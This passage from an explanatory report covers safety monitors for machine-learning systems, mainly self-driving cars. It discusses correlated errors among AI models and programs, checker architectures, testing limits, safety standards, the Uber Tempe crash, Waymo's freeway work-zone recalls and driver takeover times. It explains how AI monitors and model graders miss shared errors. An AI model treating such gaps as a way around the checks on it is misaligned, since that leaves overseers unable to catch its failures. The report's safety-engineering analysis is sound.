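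Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed it. Their original conclusion, drawn from one small problem, was fairly modest. They concluded that voting may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, but not that it is useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. Of the 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language tried, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many had the same fault, using the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest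 circle that contains them.

Voting still helped. Groups of three programs averaged 131 failures, compared with 387 for a single program, and 68% of the possible groups never failed. But the groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures, and none had more than 419. Voting seems to have removed almost every isolated fault but not the shared one.

### Correlated errors among AI models

AI models often train on overlapping data, which gives them another reason to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more often their errors matched, even when they came from different companies. Some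 of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since two good models would both give the right answer and be marked wrong.

A model is worse at checking another model's work when both make the same errors. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and so overrated models less accurate than itself.

Disagreement between models is also a weaker warning than it seems, because models can fail on the same cases. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) studied two AI agents that triage cases, each wrong a little under 20% of the time. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in 3.8% of cases, but both were wrong in 13.4%. So when one agent was wrong, the other was also wrong about 69% of the time. The agents agreed in 57% of the cases where the system made an error, and a monitor that flags disagreement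 would have missed those errors.

Adding more models does not solve this. If the errors of $m$ models have equal variance and correlate with each other at $\rho$, averaging the models is worth as much as averaging

$$n=\frac{m}{1+\rho\,(m-1)}$$

independent ones, which follows from a formula in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026). However many models there are, $n$ cannot exceed $1/\rho$. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three AI models correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of people. At 0.77, three models are worth 1.2 independent ones, and any number of them is worth at most 1.3. At 0.2, three people are worth 2.1 and a large crowd is worth five.

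Mixing different models helps somewhat. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs from a mix of models raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was 24%.

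Failures coincided more strongly on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size, but much of the difference may come from the number of tests. The score that Nogueira and colleagues used grows with that number, and each problem had about 21 edge cases compared with 10 ordinary inputs. If the difference is real, it is a problem for monitors, which matter most in unusual situations.

A majority vote among models can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right.

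All these experiments compare models that do the same task. A driving system and its monitor do different tasks, so they may share fewer errors, but they often share inputs. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024), for example, describes a learned monitor that takes the same inputs as the component it monitors, so a smeared lens could cause errors in both. The 20% used above is only an illustration, and the real figure for a driving system could be much higher or lower.

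### A checker with an easier job

One way to reduce shared errors is to give the monitor a simpler task. In a doer/checker design, a complex component proposes an action and a much simpler one decides whether to allow it. Finding a good path through traffic is hard, but checking that the car can stop in time takes a line of arithmetic. At speed $v$, with reaction time $t$ and braking deceleration $a$, the car needs a distance of

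$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) needs about 43 metres to stop, assuming a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 6 m/s². The checker brakes whenever the clear road ahead is shorter than that. Engineers can verify this rule on paper, which they cannot do for a large neural network. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes placing monitors of this type beside a learned component so that the simpler part provides the protection.

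In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a high-performance controller normally runs the system while a simple, well-verified backup stands by. Switching logic hands control to the backup while it can still recover. With the figures above, a handover 60 metres from an obstacle leaves room to stop, but one at 30 metres does not, however reliable the backup is. Hodge and colleagues describe a version for a controller trained by trial and error. Its switching logic calculates which states the system could reach in the near future and switches if any of them is dangerous.

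Both designs assume that the checker has accurate information. If the car's vision network mistakes an overturned trailer for open road, the checker may receive a clear distance of 200 metres, calculate correctly from that wrong figure, and let the car drive on. Dario and colleagues note that traditional safety monitors work well when engineers can measure the system's state and define the hazards formally, but that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks. Checking that a picture contains no pedestrian is about as hard as finding the pedestrian. For vision, these designs therefore only move the regress from the checker to the data it uses.

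### Other sensors, hard limits and cautious defaults

A different sensor can give the checker its own data. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light, so it could detect the trailer as an obstacle even if nothing like it was in the training data. This works only if the two sensors fail for different reasons. Darkness affects a camera much more than lidar, but heavy snow can degrade both. A second sensor also doesn't help if the car misinterprets correct data. Camera and lidar may both correctly detect a construction worker holding a stop sign, and the car may still mistake the worker for an ordinary pedestrian.

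Different detection methods can complement each other in the same way. In the runway test, the out-of-distribution detector caught the errors that the error monitor missed under heavy noise. But combining monitors also combines their false alarms. If two unrelated monitors each flag 1% of ordinary miles and either can stop the car, the car stops on about 2% of those miles.

A hard limit on speed or force reduces harm without detecting anything. At 20 km/h a car has about a sixth of the kinetic energy it has at 50 km/h, and with the same deceleration it brakes to a stop within 3 metres instead of 16. The limit works whatever caused the error, as long as a fault in the driving software cannot also disable the limiter. But a very slow car is a hazard on a freeway, and even at low speed a car can injure a person trapped beneath it, as in the Cruise crash.

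Engineers also have to plan for a monitor that crashes or stops receiving data. A cautious default treats silence as an alarm, so the car may continue only while it keeps receiving a signal that all is well. A system can treat disagreement between two programs the same way. Knight and Leveson describe a system at Swedish State Railways in which two programs controlled the signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if their results differed. On the Airbus A310, the control system for the slats and flaps disconnected if its two programs' outputs differed by more than a set amount. The crew could still fly and land safely using backup procedures.

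This approach depends on a safe state to fall back on. A train can usually wait at a red signal, but a car that stops in a freeway lane creates a new danger. One event can also trigger the cautious default in many vehicles at once, much as the San Francisco blackout set off a surge of requests for help. The default also offers no protection when a monitor misses a problem or when two programs produce the same wrong output.

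### When the regress is harmless

The regress would do no harm if each layer were easier to verify than the one it watches, and the last were simple enough for engineers to prove correct. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, put this argument into mathematical form. They consider two channels, A and B, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. Channel A is complex and fails with probability $p_A$ each time the system needs it. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it never fails. Engineers cannot be certain of this, so let $q_B$ be the probability that B is imperfect. Both channels can fail together only if A fails and B is imperfect, so

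$$P(\text{both fail})\le p_A\,q_B$$

We can multiply A's failure rate by the probability that B has a fault, although we could not multiply two miss rates, because B either has a fault or does not, and this does not change between situations. The bound allows for the worst case, in which a faulty B fails every time A does. If A fails in 1 situation in 10,000 and engineers are 99% sure that B is perfect, both fail in at most 1 in a million. This is the same figure as at the start, but it does not assume that the failures have unrelated causes.

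The 1% here is the chance that the checker misses any failures at all, not the share of failures it misses. If every car in a fleet has the same checker, there is a 99% chance that no failure gets past it and a 1% chance that up to 100 per million do. Quoting only the average of 1 in a million leaves out the possibility of a serious fault throughout the fleet. The two probabilities also have to be justified separately, which is difficult if the same doubts apply to both channels, as when both rely on the same description of the hazards.

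In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the argument to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which fails so rarely that it is almost as good as a perfect one in practice. The learned monitors described so far cannot meet even this standard. They are known to miss cases, so $q_B$ is 1 and the bound is no better than A's own failure rate.

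A simple checker can also fail because its rule is wrong. The stopping rule above assumes a deceleration of 6 m/s². On ice that allows only 1 m/s², the car would need 210 metres instead of 43. A proof that the software computes the formula correctly would not reveal this error.

### How much testing a monitor needs

When engineers cannot prove that a monitor is correct, they have to test it on failures. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of them, they need a run of $n$ failures without a miss that is long enough to be unlikely if the miss rate were really 1%:

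$$0.99^{\,n}\le 0.05,\qquad n\ge 299$$

If the monitor misses one failure, testers need 473 failures in total. The failures must be independent, so 300 camera frames of the same overlooked pedestrian count for little more than one. They must also be representative of the failures the monitor will encounter on the road.

This last condition is the hardest to meet. A system that fails in 1 situation in 10,000 must go through about 3 million situations to produce 299 failures, and someone must find those failures without relying on the monitor under test. Engineers can stage failures instead, for example with dummies or blurred images, but only of kinds they have thought of. In the earlier example, staged tests might include none of the 20% of failures that have a shared cause. They would then correctly measure a miss rate of 1% on the rest, but the miss rate on the road would be 20.8%.

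A random sample of failures from real driving would include kinds that nobody had foreseen, in proportion to how often they occur. But the sample would represent only past roads and conditions. Conformal prediction's guarantee has the same limitation.

Software updates also make old test results less useful. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini, 2022) simulated a car with a learned controller and a separate safety monitor. Further training of the controller could make the monitor less effective, and sometimes made the vehicle less safe even though the controller itself was safer. As a hypothetical example, a controller might fail 100 times, with the monitor catching 90 of those failures. After more training, it might fail only 40 times but in less familiar ways, so that the monitor catches 25 and uncaught failures rise from 10 to 15.

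Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods cannot feasibly measure the very low failure rates required of life-critical software. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure. Combining two less reliable systems would avoid this testing only if they fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates either.

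### What safety assurance asks for

Testing alone is not enough, so developers write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Hodge and colleagues describe how to build one for learned components. Engineers begin with the hazards of the whole vehicle and derive each component's requirements from them. Independent testers then check the trained model, and the vehicle records any breach of the requirements during operation, because a breach can invalidate the argument.

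Hodge and colleagues also criticise researchers who treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of its safety, since a system that performs correctly 99% of the time may still cause serious hazards in the remaining 1%. For this reason, Hodge and colleagues recommend redundant monitoring, though additional monitors help only to the extent that they miss different failures.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, 2022) proposes measuring three effects of a monitor on the whole system: how much danger it removes, how much remains, and how much useful operation it prevents. In the example with 20% shared causes, the monitor catches 99% of ordinary failures, but that rate doesn't measure the remaining danger or the lost operation. If every failure counts as equally dangerous, the monitor removes 79.2 failures per million situations and leaves 20.8. If it also flags 1%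 of normal situations, it interrupts about 10,000 of them per million.

Three standards apply this kind of reasoning to vehicles:

- **ISO 21448** (2022) covers hazards that arise although nothing is broken, for instance because a perception system is not good enough. It distinguishes known from unknown hazardous scenarios, and developers have to show that the remaining risk from both is acceptably low.
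- **UL 4600** (2020) requires a safety case for an autonomous product, including evidence that developers continue to collect once it is in use. It does not prescribe a particular design or a pass mark.
- **ISO/PAS 8800** (2024) deals with AI in road vehicles, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release.

None of them sets a maximum miss rate for a monitor. Slides on ISO/PAS 8800 from a February 2024 meeting of IFIP, an international federation of computing societies, listed basic questions about AI safety, including which metrics developers should measure and what values would be acceptable. A manufacturer therefore has to choose its own maximum and defend both that figure and its assumption about how often the system and the monitor fail together.

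## Failure detection in self-driving vehicles

Engineers can place monitors at several points in a self-driving car, and those at each point detect different failures. For example, a driverless car on a freeway at night, in light rain, might come to a line of cones closing the right-hand lane, with people working behind them and a patrol car with flashing lights holding back the traffic. The car's sensors record the scene. Its perception software turns the recordings into a list of objects, its prediction software estimates where those objects will go, and its planner chooses a path.

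### What each monitor can detect

The simplest monitors check the sensors. They can count how many laser pulses return to the lidar, look for a patch of the camera image that never changes, or test whether the camera and lidar give the same distance to a truck. In this scene, they might find that rain has blurred one camera. They raise no alarm if every sensor works but the software misreads a sharp image of the cones.

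Another monitor compares conditions with the operational design domain (ODD). If its map includes the closures that road agencies have announced, the car can take another route without having to recognise traffic cones. But the map will not be updated in time if police are clearing debris or a crew starts work early.

Most of the methods described so far monitor perception. Eren Aydemir of the truck maker Ford Otosan told a 2025 workshop that perception networks tend to be overconfident in fog, poor light and partly blocked views, according to USC Viterbi's *When Self-Driving Trucks Don’t Know What They Don’t Know* (2025). Rescaling the networks' confidence scores helped his team only a little. Dropout sampling, with five passes over each image, worked better. The team used it to choose difficult images for further training, which raised accuracy by 3%, but this doesn't show that the same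 scores would make good alarms on the road.

A perception monitor might well flag an overturned trailer, but in the work zone every object is familiar and it may find nothing wrong.

A self-driving car can also look for signs of an unfamiliar situation by checking its forecasts against what happens a moment later. For example, it might expect the vehicle ahead to stay in its lane, with a standard deviation of half a metre sideways. If that vehicle moves three metres to the left, the forecast was off by six standard deviations. One large error may just be due to a careless driver, but if five vehicles in a row swerve at the same spot, something is probably blocking the road. This method needs other vehicles ahead, so it doesn't help on an empty freeway.

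A monitor on the planner can check whether the chosen path leaves room to stop or crosses a line of cones. It can also raise an alarm when even the best available path looks bad, which is often a good time to ask for help. Like the stopping rule described earlier, it cannot account for cones that the perception system missed.

### Learning from past test drives

A monitor can also treat the whole driving system as a black box and learn what usually happens before a failure. It learns from test drives in which the safety driver took over because the system got into difficulty, which engineers call a disengagement.

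Christopher Kuhn and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich worked with BMW to predict disengagements, situations in which a driver has to intervene. In *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion of State and Camera Information* (2020), they used about 2,500 recorded disengagements. They trained one network on camera images and another on data about the car's state, such as speed and steering angle, then combined the two predictions. The combined method predicted disengagements up to seven seconds ahead with an accuracy above 85%.

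In seven seconds at 20 metres per second, the car covers 140 metres, more than three times the 43 metres it needs to stop under the earlier assumptions. The accuracy is harder to interpret. If the monitor correctly classified 85% of both dangerous and ordinary sequences, and judged consecutive seven-second stretches of driving, it would raise about 77 false alarms an hour.

The training examples also record human decisions. A nervous safety driver takes over in situations the car would have handled, and a distracted one lets it make mistakes, so the monitor learns to predict human interventions as well as the car's failures.

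### Predicting crashes in simulation

In a simulator, researchers can let the car crash and so avoid relying on a safety driver's judgement. Andrea Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle this way in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2020). They trained autoencoders on images from normal driving and measured how badly the autoencoders reconstructed each new image. To set the error threshold for an alarm, they fitted a probability curve to the errors on normal images and chose how many false alarms they would accept. They then added darkness, rain, snow and fog, and recorded when the simulated car left the road or crashed. SelfOracle predicted 77% of these failures, up to six seconds in advance.

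Later monitors did better in the same simulator. ThirdEye (2022), from a team that again included Stocco, treats unusual attention maps as a warning. These maps show which parts of an image most influence the steering. ThirdEye predicted 98% of failures, up to three seconds ahead. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) found that disagreement within an ensemble of networks outperformed both autoencoders and attention maps, detecting most failures without any false alarms.

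These figures are much better than those detectors achieve on difficult photographs, and the task probably explains a good part of the difference. The simulated cars only had to stay on a track, and most of the dangerous conditions changed the whole image. None of the three experiments tested a hazard like a coned-off lane, which changes only a small part of the image but greatly affects where the car may drive.

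### Strange objects on the road

In anomaly segmentation, the monitor scores every pixel of an image for unfamiliarity, so it can outline a fallen ladder in an otherwise ordinary street. Robin Chan and colleagues built a widely used benchmark for the task, *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021). One of its two main image collections shows unusual things anywhere in the scene, such as animals and odd vehicles, and the other shows obstacles on the road ahead.

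The table gives the share of normal pixels that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of anomalous pixels. The second detector learned from example outliers, much as in outlier exposure.

| Detector | Unusual things anywhere | Obstacles on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 72% | 17% |
| Training on outliers | 15% | 0.75% |

The improvement is large, and more recent networks have reduced the errors further. But even a 0.75% error rate matters. If the road ahead fills 400,000 pixels, the detector wrongly flags an average of 3,000 of them per image. These errors are easy to filter out when they are scattered across the road, but a patch of them looks like an obstacle, and the car may brake unnecessarily, for example for a shadow.

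A detector of this kind suits the ladder better than the work zone, where the car has to understand an arrangement of ordinary objects.

### Asking a language model whether the scene makes sense

Language models may be able to recognise when familiar objects are arranged in a misleading way, because their training text describes so many situations. Amine Elhafsi and colleagues tested this in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023). An object detector lists what is in the camera image, and a language model checks the list for anything that could mislead the driving system. In one example, a truck is carrying traffic lights. Every object is familiar and correctly labelled, but a car that treats the lights as working signals may stop in the middle of a road.

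Converting an image to text can lose the detail that matters. The list "cone, cone, cone, worker" does not include which side of the cones the car is about to drive on. Language models are also slow. If an answer takes two seconds, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 40 metres before the answer arrives, so it needs 83 metres of clear road to wait and still be able to stop.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Rohan Sinha and colleagues, 2024) addresses the delay caused by slow language models. A fast detector turns a description of the scene into a list of numbers and compares it with stored descriptions of normal scenes. If the difference is large, a slower language model decides whether the vehicle should carry on or switch to a fallback, such as landing a drone. While that model runs, the planner chooses only paths that keep every fallback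 possible. Even with a fairly small language model, the fast detector found anomalies better than a large GPT model that reasoned in words.

These systems remain research prototypes. In October 2025, at the workshop where Aydemir spoke, panelists from Qualcomm, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman agreed that ChatGPT-style models were not yet adequate for autonomous vehicles, USC Viterbi reported. Models have improved a good deal since then, but the mismatch Wagner and colleagues found in 2026 between models' reasoning and their planned actions suggests that the concern still applies.

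### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed what the software computed in the seconds before the crash. Its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, shows that the sensors had detected her early enough for the car to stop.

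The distances below are approximate and assume a steady 20 metres per second, close to the car's actual speed until it began to slow.

| Time before impact | Classification | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | 112 m |
| 5.2 s | Other object | 104 m |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | 84 m |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternating between vehicle and other | 76 to 54 m |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | 52 m |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | 30 m |
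| 1.2 s | Bicycle, in the car's path | 24 m |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software predicted an object's path from its recorded positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object, and at first treated the reclassified object as stationary. It therefore repeatedly lost the record of Herzberg's movement as she walked steadily towards the car's lane.

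The system detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then did nothing for one second, a pause Uber had built in because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently for no reason. With 0.2 seconds left, the car sounded an alarm and began to slow. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, took the steering wheel just before impact.

On the earlier assumptions, the car needed 43 metres to stop, so braking at 2.6 seconds would still have been enough. A simple monitor that counted changes in an object's classification could have raised an alarm before then. It would also have gone off for many distant, indistinct objects that posed no danger, the problem Uber's pause was meant to avoid. These false alarms would have been easier to tolerate if the response were milder, such as easing off the accelerator whenever an object near the car's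 path kept changing class.

Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own emergency braking system as an independent check, but Uber disabled it during automated driving so that it would not conflict with Uber's system. In simulations of the crash, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. For several seconds before the crash, the car had the information it needed to stop, but no component acted on it.

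### Waymo's year on the freeway

Waymo's cars are far more capable than Uber's was and carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo opened freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Its cars began driving into work zones the following spring.

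Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists the early cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones. One car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into a work zone on 11 April, and another five did the same on 19 April. Crews had planned these closures in advance, so better map information could have kept the cars away. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures.

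On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, a passenger, Elliot Slade, recalled construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance during a drive that month, and said that the car sped up. His account is consistent with a system that did not detect that anything was wrong, but it is only one account, and the recall report does not describe individual trips.

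On 8 June, Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, and the company began fixing them with new software on 16 June. Freeway rides began to resume on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless vehicle had the update. According to NHTSA, the new software recognised work zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a work zone.

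Despite the repair, eight more cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, explains that the cars failed to recognise closures marked by cones, patrol cars or work vehicles. Three cars that drove into a work zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November are probably among the eight.

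The attempt to pass the police on Interstate 280 came the following day, during a traffic break, in which a patrol car with its lights on weaves across all the lanes so that nobody can overtake. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the manoeuvre confused him the first time he met it, but that he naturally slowed down and stayed behind. A system that treats the patrol car as one more erratic vehicle might try to pass it to reach the empty road beyond. Waymo has not published an explanation.

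Also on 6 November, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could operate, so that they would encounter fewer closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones. Waymo added further restrictions on 10 and 11 November, Tiền Phong reported. Tightening the ODD works only if the new limits cover the places where trouble will occur, and those set on 6 November evidently did not.

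California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued its order on 11 November, and it became public six days later. The department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the November incidents had happened despite the corrective action after May. Before lifting the order, it wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, CBS News reported. The department had given no timetable, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets but continued testing there with people behind the wheel.

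On 20 November Waymo announced two further recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over police officers directing traffic by hand. The company was still developing the permanent remedy for the freeway problem, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times). Together the recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 30 November 2026).

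### Recognising a hazard and driving on

Waymo's June recall report attributes the incursions to the system failing to recognise the work zone "and/or" giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The report does not give a breakdown by cause for the seven Bay Area cars.

The difference matters a great deal for a monitor. Suppose a planner gives each possible harm $i$ a weight $w_i$, estimates its probability $P_i$ on a given path, and picks the path with the lowest total:

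$$C=\sum_i w_i P_i$$

In this simplified example with invented numbers, a truck is drifting towards the car. Staying in the open lane carries a 1% chance of a collision. A collision has a weight of 1,000, so that path has a penalty of 10. The other path leads between the cones into the closed lane.

| | Probability that the lane is closed | Weight of entering a closed lane | Cost of entering | Chosen path |
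|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the closure and ranks it well | 100% | 50 | 50 | Stay |
| Fails to recognise it | 4% | 50 | 2 | Enter |
| Recognises it but ranks it too low | 100% | 5 | 5 | Enter |

The two failures look identical from outside. If the car does not recognise the closure, a perception monitor might help, for example by flagging unusual features or a disagreement between camera and map. The monitor would not help if the car recognises the closure but ranks it too low, because perception has worked correctly. A checker on the planner could help there, with a rule such as "never cross a line of cones unless a collision is otherwise unavoidable". But whoever writes that rule must still decide which hazard comes first, and can make the same mistake as the planner's designers.

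Slowing down whenever the car may be in a work zone is a sensible addition, because the car doesn't have to be certain. If there is no work zone, the passenger loses a little time, though slowing unexpectedly on a freeway carries some risk of a rear-end collision.

Waymo's flood recall shows that a self-driving car can recognise a hazard and still respond wrongly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes this defect, stating that on faster roads the car may slow but not stop when it detects such water. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

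The car already had the warning it needed, but it treated possibly impassable water as a reason for caution when it should have stopped, so a better out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would have made no difference. The same day, Waymo began to use weather information and altered maps to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood, while it worked on a permanent fix. These limits seem to have left gaps. In May, the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News.

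The recall over hand signals involves another kind of failure. In May 2026, a Waymo reached a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. It recognised the signal to stop and stopped at the line. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer. When the way ahead cleared, the car drove off without permission and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. Tiền Phong reports that the system had not kept the instruction in force while the officer was out of sight. Waymo knew of no other collision with this cause and completed a software update on 6 November.

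Eight years earlier, Uber's software had lost track of Herzberg's movement in a similar way. Both systems had the right information and then dropped it, Uber's because its label for Herzberg changed and the other because a truck or car blocked its view. A monitor that judges each camera image separately cannot detect this failure, because each image may look ordinary. The monitor has to compare the present plan with the information the system had a few seconds earlier.

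### A low crash rate and poor recognition of rare scenes

Potter reported Waymo's claim that its driverless cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury. Outsiders can check part of the calculation, because NHTSA requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. The comparison also needs a human crash rate for the same kinds of road, which is harder to establish, partly because people do not report every minor crash.

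The best-known outside assessment of Waymo is a 2024 study by the reinsurance company Swiss Re, though Waymo staff took part in it. Over 25.3 million driverless miles, the study found nine insurance claims for property damage and two for injury, compared with about 78 and 26 expected for human drivers. These are reductions of 88% and 92%. Two injury claims are a small sample, but the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is still a reduction of about 70%. Claims reflect legal liability, so they omit crashes for which Waymo was not responsible. The miles also predate public freeway rides, so the study provides no evidence about freeway work zones.

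There is good reason to think that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers on city streets, but this doesn't show that they recognise rare scenes well, because handling those scenes terribly would barely change the average over all miles. Waymo's reviewers judged 0.03% of miles unusual. If human drivers crashed at the same rate everywhere, and Waymo's cars crashed 100 times as often as humans on the unusual miles, those miles would add crashes equal to 3% of the human total. The cars would still have 82% fewer crashes than humans overall if their crash rate on ordinary miles was 85% lower.

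The average does not include the freeway incidents, because Waymo reported no collisions in any of them. The company provides over half a million trips a week. At that rate, it made roughly 2.9 million trips between 1 October and 9 November. On 11 of them, or about 1 in 260,000, the car drove into a closed freeway lane. The rate per freeway trip must be higher, since most of Waymo's service area is ordinary streets.

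Eleven incursions in 40 days is about 100 a year. Nobody knows how often one would lead to a car hitting a worker. If it were once in 200, the fleet would hit a worker about every two years, and more often as it grew. Crash statistics would not reveal this risk until someone was hit, so a regulator who wants to know earlier has to count the incursions, as the DMV did.

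## Handing control to the driver, or stopping safely

A car that detects trouble can hand control to the person in the driver's seat, if there is one, or stop on its own. Both take time and skill, and a mistake in either can cause a crash even if the alarm was correct.

### From the alarm to competent driving

A takeover starts with a takeover request, usually a sound together with a symbol on the dashboard. A driver who has been reading then has to:

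1. look up at the road,
2. put both hands on the wheel and a foot near the pedals,
3. work out what is happening, including what is beside and behind the car,
4. decide what to do, and
5. do it without losing control.

Most experiments measure takeover time, which runs from the request to take over to the driver's first deliberate braking, steering or button press. Drivers can act before they understand the scene, so a short takeover time does not guarantee a good takeover. The time budget runs from the request until the car reaches the obstacle or the limit of its abilities.

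*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) compared giving drivers five or seven seconds to take control in a BMW driving simulator. Thirty-two BMW employees sat in a simulated car that drove itself along a three-lane freeway at 120 km/h. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and gave them a distracting task on a screen. The vehicle ahead then swerved aside to reveal a crash blocking the lane, and the takeover request sounded at the same moment. A second group encountered the same crash while driving manually, with no warning sound.

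The table gives the average for each group. Peak acceleration combines braking and cornering. On a dry road, the tyres start to slide at roughly 10 m/s².

| Time budget | First braking | First steering | Peak acceleration after a takeover | Peak acceleration, manual drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 2.1 s | 2.3 s | 6.8 m/s² | 2.9 m/s² |
| 7 s | 3.1 s | 3.7 s | 5.7 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers given less time reacted sooner but still had less distance in which to stop. With five seconds' warning, a driver who braked at the average moment had 98 metres left and needed a steady deceleration of 5.7 m/s² to stop within it. With seven seconds, the driver had 130 metres and needed 4.3 m/s².

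Both groups braked and swerved two to three times as hard as the manual drivers. Even drivers with a seven-second budget manoeuvred harder than manual drivers with five, so the two extra seconds did not make up for the distraction. The groups were small, with 28 takeovers and 13 manual drives analysed, and the difference in peak acceleration between the two budgets could be due to chance.

Most of the drivers who changed lanes did not look over their shoulder first. The researchers had left the middle lane empty, but on a real road, a driver who took over quickly without checking could have hit a car in the blind spot.

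Drivers take much longer to take back control when nothing forces them to hurry. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to do so with no hazard ahead, sometimes while reading a newspaper. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At the simulated 70 mph, a car covers about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. Drivers were slower when reading, and their times varied more.

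The slowest of these drivers might well have reacted faster in an emergency. Their times matter more for planned handovers, such as one before a motorway exit, where a hurried driver may swerve or brake unnecessarily. Eriksson and Stanton therefore want designers to allow for the whole range of drivers instead of the average driver.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 to 19.8 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, which again suggests that people use the time they have. Holding a phone or tablet added about 1.3 seconds. Drivers responded about a second faster the second time they took over, so experiments that test the same people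 repeatedly may underestimate takeover times for owners who have to take over only twice a year.

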